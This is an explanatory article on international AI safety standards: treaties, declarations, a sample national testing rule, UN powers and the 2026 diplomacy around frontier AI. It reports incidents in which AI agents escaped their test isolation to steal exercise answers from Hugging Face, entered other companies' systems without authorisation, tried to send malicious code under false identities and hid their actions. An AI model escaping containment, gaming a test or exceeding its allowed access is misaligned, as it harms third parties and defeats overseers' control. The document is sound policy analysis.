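# International AI safety standards and whether individual countries can enact them under their own laws

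## What an AI safety standard is and what it means for a country to enact one

An AI safety standard is a requirement for how an AI model must be tested, safeguarded, documented or reported on. Governments, companies and international bodies all write such standards. Their legal weight varies widely, from treaty clauses that bind states to published policies that a company can change at will. In 2026 national leaders and the heads of AI companies called for common standards for the most capable models, but those calls did not by themselves change any country's law. A standard becomes law for a company only when a legislature or regulator with power over that company adopts it. A country can usually do this without a treaty or a United Nations decision.

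### Frontier models and why their risks cross borders

These standards concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate software for its user. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers need a fixed measure to identify them. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by computing power, as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The statute also requires a state department to review that definition every year.

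The case for shared rules rests mainly on two risks, misuse and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that criminal and state-linked groups already use such systems in cyberattacks. Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for that. By September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a leaders' statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), described systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

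These risks cross borders. A developer in one country sells access to its models in dozens of others, and an attacker can use a model built on one continent against a hospital on another. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Nobody can recall weights after publication, as Bengio and colleagues point out in their report, so a country that forbids publication at home still faces copies from abroad. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, told a UN Security Council meeting that individual countries cannot contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The French presidency likewise stated in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Both statements concern what national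 rules can achieve. Countries have much more latitude in what they may lawfully enact.

### Four kinds of text called "standards"

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty rule | States, by negotiation | States that have consented, usually by ratification | The state answers to the other parties; a company faces a penalty only under national law |
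| Political declaration | Governments, sometimes together with companies | Nobody, under international law | Criticism and lost trust |
| Technical standard | Expert committees in bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | Nobody, until a law or contract requires compliance | A lost certificate or contract; a legal penalty only where a law requires compliance |
| Developer's own safety policy | The company | The company, by its own choice, until a law holds it to its word | Bad publicity; a fine where a statute provides one |

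A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever its title. Signing one is usually only a first step. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which may happen later or never. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*.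 The EU is not a member state, so all three of those are still missing.

Political declarations can look much like treaties. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, is working on how to tell the two apart. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional definition from the Commission's drafting committee, which describes a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Labels are a poor guide, because some ministries reserve the word "agreement" for treaties while the Commission also uses it for non-binding texts. The wording of demands can also mislead. The September Call published by the President of the Republic of Finland asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but does not legally require any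 company to test. The UN framework convention on AI safety that Singapore proposed the same month would be a treaty (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Fife noted that a non-binding agreement may still have binding effects under a participant's own internal law, and some members of the committee added that it can count as practice when lawyers interpret an existing treaty.

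Technical standards have a more modest role. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert discussion that included one account of where they fit: public debate leads to principles, principles to regulation, regulation to standards that show how to carry it out, and standards to assurance, the checking of compliance. For example, if a statute orders developers to test for cyberattack capability, a technical standard could specify which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how to record the results.

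Developers also write their own policies. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, and that most risk management of this sort remains voluntary. In California, however, SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company still writes the framework that the state enforces, and it can weaken that framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

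### A sample rule

The proposals of 2026 have a common core, which a legislature might put into a short clause. Call it the sample rule:

> (1) If a frontier model crosses the capability threshold, its developer may release it in this country only after an independent evaluator has tested it and sent the results to the national authority.
>
> (2) A model crosses the threshold if screening by the developer or the authority indicates that it could (a) substantially help a non-expert make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, (b) carry out a damaging cyberattack without human direction, or (c) evade its developer's control.
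>
> (3) The evaluator must be qualified, must not work for the developer, and must have access to the model and to the confidential records it needs. It must test for each capability in paragraph (2), assess the strength of the safeguards against misuse, and check for signs that the model behaves differently when tested.
>
> (4) The developer must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life. A serious incident is an event in which the model causes, or nearly causes, death, serious injury or major damage to property.

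Testing before release, qualified evaluators with enough access, and incident reporting all come from the September Call that the President of the Republic of Finland published. The two reporting deadlines follow California's SB 53, which was the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 requires less than paragraph (1). A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved, but the statute does not make release conditional on their work.

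Each paragraph involves a choice. The threshold, for example, can be based on training computation or on capability. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent the US Congress a proposal that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, if the company also exceeds certain revenue or research-spending levels (Quartz, 2026). A developer can calculate a computing figure before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger because what a model can do also depends on how its developer trained it. A capability threshold is based on the danger itself, but it is somewhat circular because someone has to test the model to learn whether the law requires a test. Paragraph (2) leaves much of that initial testing to the developer, who has an interest in the result.

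The sample rule also requires an evaluation but not a passing result. Anthropic's proposal went further and would let the government block or delay a release that poses catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Under that framework, developers could also go ahead if the centre missed a deadline, so the requirement would bind them only as far as the centre's staff and tools could keep pace with new models. The sample rule sets no deadline for the evaluator, so developers could not go ahead because an evaluation was late, but an understaffed evaluator could hold up a harmless product.

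Much also depends on how a standard defines its terms. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after the United States passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The words "or nearly causes" in paragraph (4) would cover at least some thefts that ended without harm, along with many other near misses, but would also lead to disputes about what counts as "nearly".

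### The power to legislate at home

A national parliament could pass the sample rule without foreign approval, because the starting point in international law is that each state governs its own territory. The United Nations' 1949 *Draft Declaration on Rights and Duties of States* describes a right to exercise jurisdiction over the state's territory "and over all persons and things therein", subject to immunities such as those of foreign diplomats. The draft never became a treaty, so it is evidence of the principle, not its source. A later UN General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states also supports the principle. It lists a duty not to intervene in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction, in accordance with the UN Charter, which is a treaty. However, a particular measure may be forbidden by the state's own constitution or by a rule of international law,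 often one the state accepted in an earlier treaty.

Legislatures have passed AI laws without first being bound by a treaty. California, which is not a sovereign state, passed its statute with no treaty behind it. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention almost two years later. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU declared on ratifying that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The drawback of legislating separately is inconsistency. Robert Dickens, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, sees "very substantial inconsistencies" among the new laws, although he finds some core principles emerging.

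A treaty adds a duty owed to other states. If a country passes the sample rule on its own initiative and a new government later repeals it, developers no longer have to follow it and no foreign government has a legal complaint. If a treaty in force had required the rule, the same repeal would breach the country's duty to every other party. The parliament has the same power to pass the rule in both cases.

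### Three senses of "enact"

People who ask whether a country can "enact" an international standard may mean any of three things. Suppose an international body publishes the sample rule as a recommended text.

A parliament can write the four paragraphs, or its own version of them, into a statute. From then on, only the statute has legal force. If the international body later shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 10, the national deadline stays at 15 until parliament amends the statute.

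A parliament can instead make the outside document itself binding by passing a law that names it and requires developers to follow it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Whether the ten-day deadline then applies at home depends on whether the law refers to a fixed edition or the current one. In a limited domestic example, SB 53 lets a state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as California's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it does so. It violates Californian law if it then fails to follow the document, even if the document is guidance with no binding force of its own.

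In the third sense, a country enacts a standard to carry out a treaty duty. The state has promised other states that the rule will apply within its borders, and parliament passes an implementing statute to keep that promise. If suitable law already exists, the state may point to it instead, as the EU did with its AI Act. A developer might notice no difference between the three senses, since the duty to test and report could be worded identically in each. They differ in who can change the rule afterwards and whether another state may object.

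A country's constitution may limit what it can do in any of these ways, by protecting companies' rights or reserving the subject for another level of government. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (displaces) it, and it pre-empts local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025. Trade agreements also constrain countries, especially when a testing rule treats foreign models worse than domestic ones. Another limit is how far a state's law may extend abroad, since many countries will be regulating developers with no office or staff within their borders. The *Lotus* case of 1927 is the classic starting point on that question.

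Access to information may be the hardest limit in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries, including auditors' extensive use of such information. Paragraph (3) of the sample rule gives the evaluator a right to those records, but if the records and the people who hold them are in another country, the evaluator may need the cooperation of the developer or its home government to see them.

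## Who is asking for shared standards and who refuses

Governments have been seeking that kind of cooperation since 2023, at first mainly through voluntary promises. The UN Security Council discussed AI for the first time that July. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, called the meeting historic. In October the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima process, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Neither text created a legal duty. Under the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety policy, to say what level of risk it would find intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

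The UN opened a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 despite American opposition, as CSIS recounts in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. All 193 member states met in Geneva for its first session in July 2026, a few weeks after the G7 had seated AI executives at the leaders' table in Évian, France. That summer's summits showed the United States and China moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, urged governments not to wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing on guardrails, The Next Web reported in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

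That summer several AI models gained internet access they were not supposed to have. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes the incidents in Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the protections isolating them and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered another company's systems without authorisation and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. On 7 September, Britain's AI minister told Parliament of similar cases, at least one of them reported by the government's AI Security Institute. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that in each case the agent had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement.

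Barrot pointed out that both companies had already promised to secure their models better, so the incidents are good evidence that voluntary promises were not enough. They are weaker evidence for the rules that leaders later requested, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test, and paragraph (1) of the sample rule, which takes effect only on release, would not have addressed harm at that stage.

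### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. It contains three requests, each to a different group.

The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including the mandatory testing and independent evaluation that the sample rule is modelled on. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. In their most ambitious and most cautiously worded request, they asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

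The list of signatories to the Call that Finland's president published on 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Two days later, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* (2026) put the number at more than 20 countries, and the Call remains open to others. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the first list, so the Call began without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

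### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency that month and used it to put frontier AI on the agenda. The meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject fell within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

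The four invited speakers agreed most closely on incident reporting. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for fast, accurate reporting and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share vulnerabilities and threats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, suggested making companies share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. His proposal would expose far more of a developer's work than the other three would.

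Altman and Amodei also asked for common testing standards. Amodei wanted them to cover misuse and loss of control, and he wanted a system that would let states check one another's commitments. He suggested starting with agreements narrow enough for every country to accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman proposed that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, a principle that appears in neither the Call nor the later Paris text. Bengio listed concentration of power as a threat, along with misuse and loss of control. Xinhua reported that he wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

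Among the government representatives, Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI. Ed Miliband, Cooper's successor as British foreign secretary, said the executives were warning that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but held that each state should set its own controls, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would give every participant a veto.

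### The American refusal

In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the US administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled Vice President Vance's effort a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity.

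President Trump repeated the refusal at the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call appeared. Secretary-General António Guterres had just asked for a global framework for managing AI risk. Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (蔺, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He explained that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the country was far ahead of China and meant to stay there (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Kratsios told the Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global structures. He offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

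At home, the administration issued an executive order in June 2026 calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The American objection therefore seems to be to control by anyone outside the United States rather than to government control as such.

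### China's position and the talks with Washington

China supports global governance but wants a different kind from the one in the Call. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services to suit its own needs. He warned against exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, because they would split technical standards and prevent systems from working together. He wanted the UN to be the main channel, developing countries to have a stronger voice, and governments to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, as the Fujian news site 东南网 reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

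Fu also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body initiated by China. He called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. It gives China a venue for discussing standards outside both the UN and the coalitions that Western governments lead. In his reported remarks, Fu favoured better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but did not ask for testing before release or for independent evaluators. He also encouraged open-source development, the approach that Chinese developers favour. Any common standard that restricted the publication of model weights would affect them heavily.

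The United States and China have also negotiated directly. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents as one of that month's main developments. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written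 statement from the talks contained that agreement.

Even so, the incident channel covers part of what Bengio and Altman asked the Council for. The US government appears willing to exchange information with a rival, as long as no third body writes the rules.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Macron convened about 50 government leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the Paris Call, and the Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration. States and companies signed the text, which contains three commitments.

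The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. They will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository that could include testing protocols and risk assessments. The existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is to help make results comparable between countries.

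Their second commitment, on responsibility, is to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Policy makers recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers the stage at which OpenAI's models broke out in July. Developers also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing safeguards from a model whose weights are public, but promise no particular remedy.

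The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and promptly report serious ones. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

Reports differ on who signed. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in a copy dated 10 November, lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), from the same day, counts six countries and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the developer Sakana AI. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China,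 Google or Meta. Germany and the European Commission, which had backed the Call, are on neither list.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the text lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk, and the wording supports this criticism. The Call had demanded mandatory testing before deployment, but in Paris the developers agreed to "support" independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. The text sets no capability threshold, deadline or penalty, and the signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

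Ten days before the Paris meeting, Barrot described the Security Council session as the first stage of a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible. The second commitment refers to the standards of national authorities, so its force depends on what each country enacts. A developer that signed has promised to comply with the sample rule wherever a parliament adopts it, but has promised very little elsewhere.

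### Britain's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom was not on the first list for the Call and chose its own forum, the G20. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). He said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards one common set of global principles and standards (B.T., 2026, *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*). He said the standards should secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare for risks. Miliband told the Security Council the same thing a day later.

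Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker", close to the United States and the EU but also working with China, India and Brazil. The G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, is attractive because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Their membership also makes agreement difficult, because the G20 works by consensus and all three told the UN in September that they wanted something other than the Call.

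Technical work on shared standards is further along than the diplomacy. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said on 12 October that the AI Security Institute would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards, that the government would publish an initial list of priority areas that afternoon, and that Britain would legislate at home wherever necessary. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of parliament asked whether the government's G20 priorities would include AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure. The Foreign Office did not commit to including either, and replied on 27 November that it would give full details of its priorities after the group's Miami summit.

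### Testing the case for common standards

Supporters of common standards argue that harm from AI crosses borders, and the incidents of 2026 support this claim well. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

States may share a danger before anyone knows the right rule for it. In September Bengio was still asking for a definition of an incident, and in November the Paris signatories were still promising to develop an evaluation framework. If states agree on a poor test now, every country that adopts it will repeat the mistake, and an international text is usually slower to correct than a statute. Separate national laws would at least let governments compare approaches. This objection is much stronger against common testing rules than against common reporting. A government can tell another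 that an AI agent has broken into its hospitals without knowing which test best predicts danger, though the two governments do need to agree on what to report.

Supporters also say that a country acting alone puts itself at a disadvantage. How far this is true depends on what the country regulates. The sample rule applies to every model released in the country, wherever its developer is based. The country's users may have to wait longer for new models, but its companies are not at a disadvantage in their home market, because foreign companies face the same requirement there. A rule on training or internal use applies mainly to developers within the country's territory, so their foreign rivals escape it. A common standard would help most with this second kind of rule, and the absence of the United States and China is most damaging there.

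The companies' own words and actions give mixed evidence about competitive pressure. Altman told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race and had slowed down unilaterally before, and Amodei promised to slow down as much as safety required. But ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing frontier AI development.

Trump objects that a common standard would remove the disadvantage by slowing everybody. That slowdown has a real downside even if one accepts the risks. Amodei himself told the Council about a newly discovered molecular machine that might lead to gene therapies, and delaying models that can assist such work could mean patients wait longer for treatment. The size of the downside depends on how long an evaluation takes and how often it prevents something worse. A standard limited to the few models above a high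 capability threshold would delay useful work less than one that covered the whole industry.

The remaining argument for shared standards is that test results must be comparable. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Two honest laboratories could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a legal threshold, and a government would have to repeat a foreign evaluation before relying on it.

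Someone has to choose the common test, but the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the companies that build them. In Paris, developers helped make the commitments that will govern them. Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". President Lula of Brazil accused a few technology companies of racing ahead without ethical limits and bypassing the UN. Delangue, who runs an AI company, told the Council that the greatest danger was asymmetry, including the gap between a few countries and the rest of the world. A costly evaluation regime could widen that gap if only large firms can afford to pass it.

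Poorer countries have another reason to hesitate. Fu said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that it would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. But poorer countries also have the most to gain from reliable shared results, since a government without a testing laboratory must otherwise rely on the developer's claims. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, which requests access to expertise and evaluation in all regions, and Sierra Leone is on the Dutch list for Paris. The public repository promised there would let such countries read the results, but they would still need seats on the committees that write the tests to influence which dangers evaluators look for, or in which languages.

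## What the United Nations can require, recommend and convene

Each of those countries has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as the United States or China, but the vote has limited legal force because the Assembly can do little more than recommend. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, let the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, start studies, encourage the development of international law and recommend measures to governments. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's internal business, such as the budget, but not on how they regulate companies. Even if all 193 members voted for the sample rule, governments would not have to enact it and developers would not have to follow it.

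The Security Council has only 15 members but much greater power, since every UN country agrees in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. Before imposing measures, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order steps short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications with a country. A state's duty to carry out these orders prevails over its obligations under other treaties. A decision takes nine votes, and under Article 27 any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

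### When the Council ordered states to legislate

Most of the Council's binding decisions deal with a particular country or conflict. But in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, the Council specified what every state's laws had to cover. Existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction mainly restrained governments, and the Council feared that terrorists and smugglers would exploit this gap. Investigators had recently exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology.

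The Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened international peace. It then decided that all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons. States also had to secure dangerous materials, control their exports and report to a new committee. The resolution left each country to draft its laws through its own procedures and did not itself create an offence for individuals. For example, a trader who sold nerve-gas ingredients in Peru could go to prison only under Peruvian law. More than 180 states have since reported to the committee, which can point out gaps and arrange help but cannot punish anyone.

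The same technique would work for the sample rule. The Security Council could find that uncontrolled frontier models are a threat to the peace, then order every state to require independent evaluation and incident reporting, and leave the penalties to national parliaments.

India and Pakistan both objected in 2004 to the Security Council acting as a legislature, although Pakistan, then a member, voted for Resolution 1540. States normally accept new duties by ratifying a treaty, often after a vote in parliament, but the resolution let 15 governments decide for everyone. It also favoured the permanent members, who can veto both new rules and the repeal of existing ones. Some critics added that permanent rules for the whole world go beyond the Council's emergency powers under the Charter, which are meant for specific threats. Defenders answered that Article 39 lets the Council decide what threatens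 the peace, and that a treaty would have taken years. Their answer is convincing when the danger is narrow and almost every government already condemns the conduct, as with terrorists and nerve gas. Governments do not agree to that extent that a company should have to wait for an evaluator before releasing a product.

France has already argued that frontier AI belongs on the Council's agenda, and a finding under Article 39 is at least conceivable, but opposition from permanent members is an obstacle. The United States proposed the measure that became resolution 1540, but it now rejects international control of AI and could veto a resolution. Russia wants each state to set its own controls. On 5 December, Guterres called the Council "paralysed" because of divisions between the great powers, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). A Council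 order to test frontier models is therefore very unlikely while these governments hold these positions.

A narrower order has better prospects, and part of it already exists. Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw the development of biological weapons by non-state actors, and help with it, whatever tools they use. This overlaps with Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop such weapons. A government could cite that duty as a reason to adopt paragraph (2)(a) of the sample rule, but it could not claim that the resolution requires the paragraph, because the 2004 text does not cover testing general-purpose products.

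### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly has so far created bodies to study and discuss AI. In August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Panel summarises existing research in an annual report and in thematic briefs, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to inspect a model or demand a company's records. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters.

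Governments agreed less once they had to appoint the Panel's members. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two scientists from the United States still joined, as did two from China. Supporters of common standards might prefer to start in the Assembly partly because a great power can be outvoted there.

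The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about whether they work, so parliaments cannot yet use its findings to choose the best testing law. It also concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, environment and users. This is a useful criticism of the sample rule, which gives the evaluator access to "the model", because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a customer connects it to a company's network.

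A thematic brief on the Hugging Face break-in followed on 21 September, ten weeks after the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. Three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is close to the finding the Council would need under Article 39. A third publication, on helping countries test AI in their own languages,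 appeared on 22 November, and the Panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

The Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, has produced less. Its co-chairs write a summary of each session. The first, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In his opening speech, Guterres named safety as his first priority and said that when countries align their testing, "safety travels with the technology", according to the United Nations record. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these areas covers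 how to test a model. Their summary, in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, presents the UN as a platform for international cooperation.

Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-led the Dialogue's safety discussions and want it to become more practical. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks. They ask for a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue before its next session. They also want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and ISO's technical standards.

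The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The founding resolution instructs its co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can change the two bodies' terms at that review. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped create both bodies, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the review is the only point at which governments can review both and potentially give them "more teeth". But any member may propose a new resolution on AI at any time, as the United States and China each did in 2024.

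### The Bridgetown call for a framework within a year

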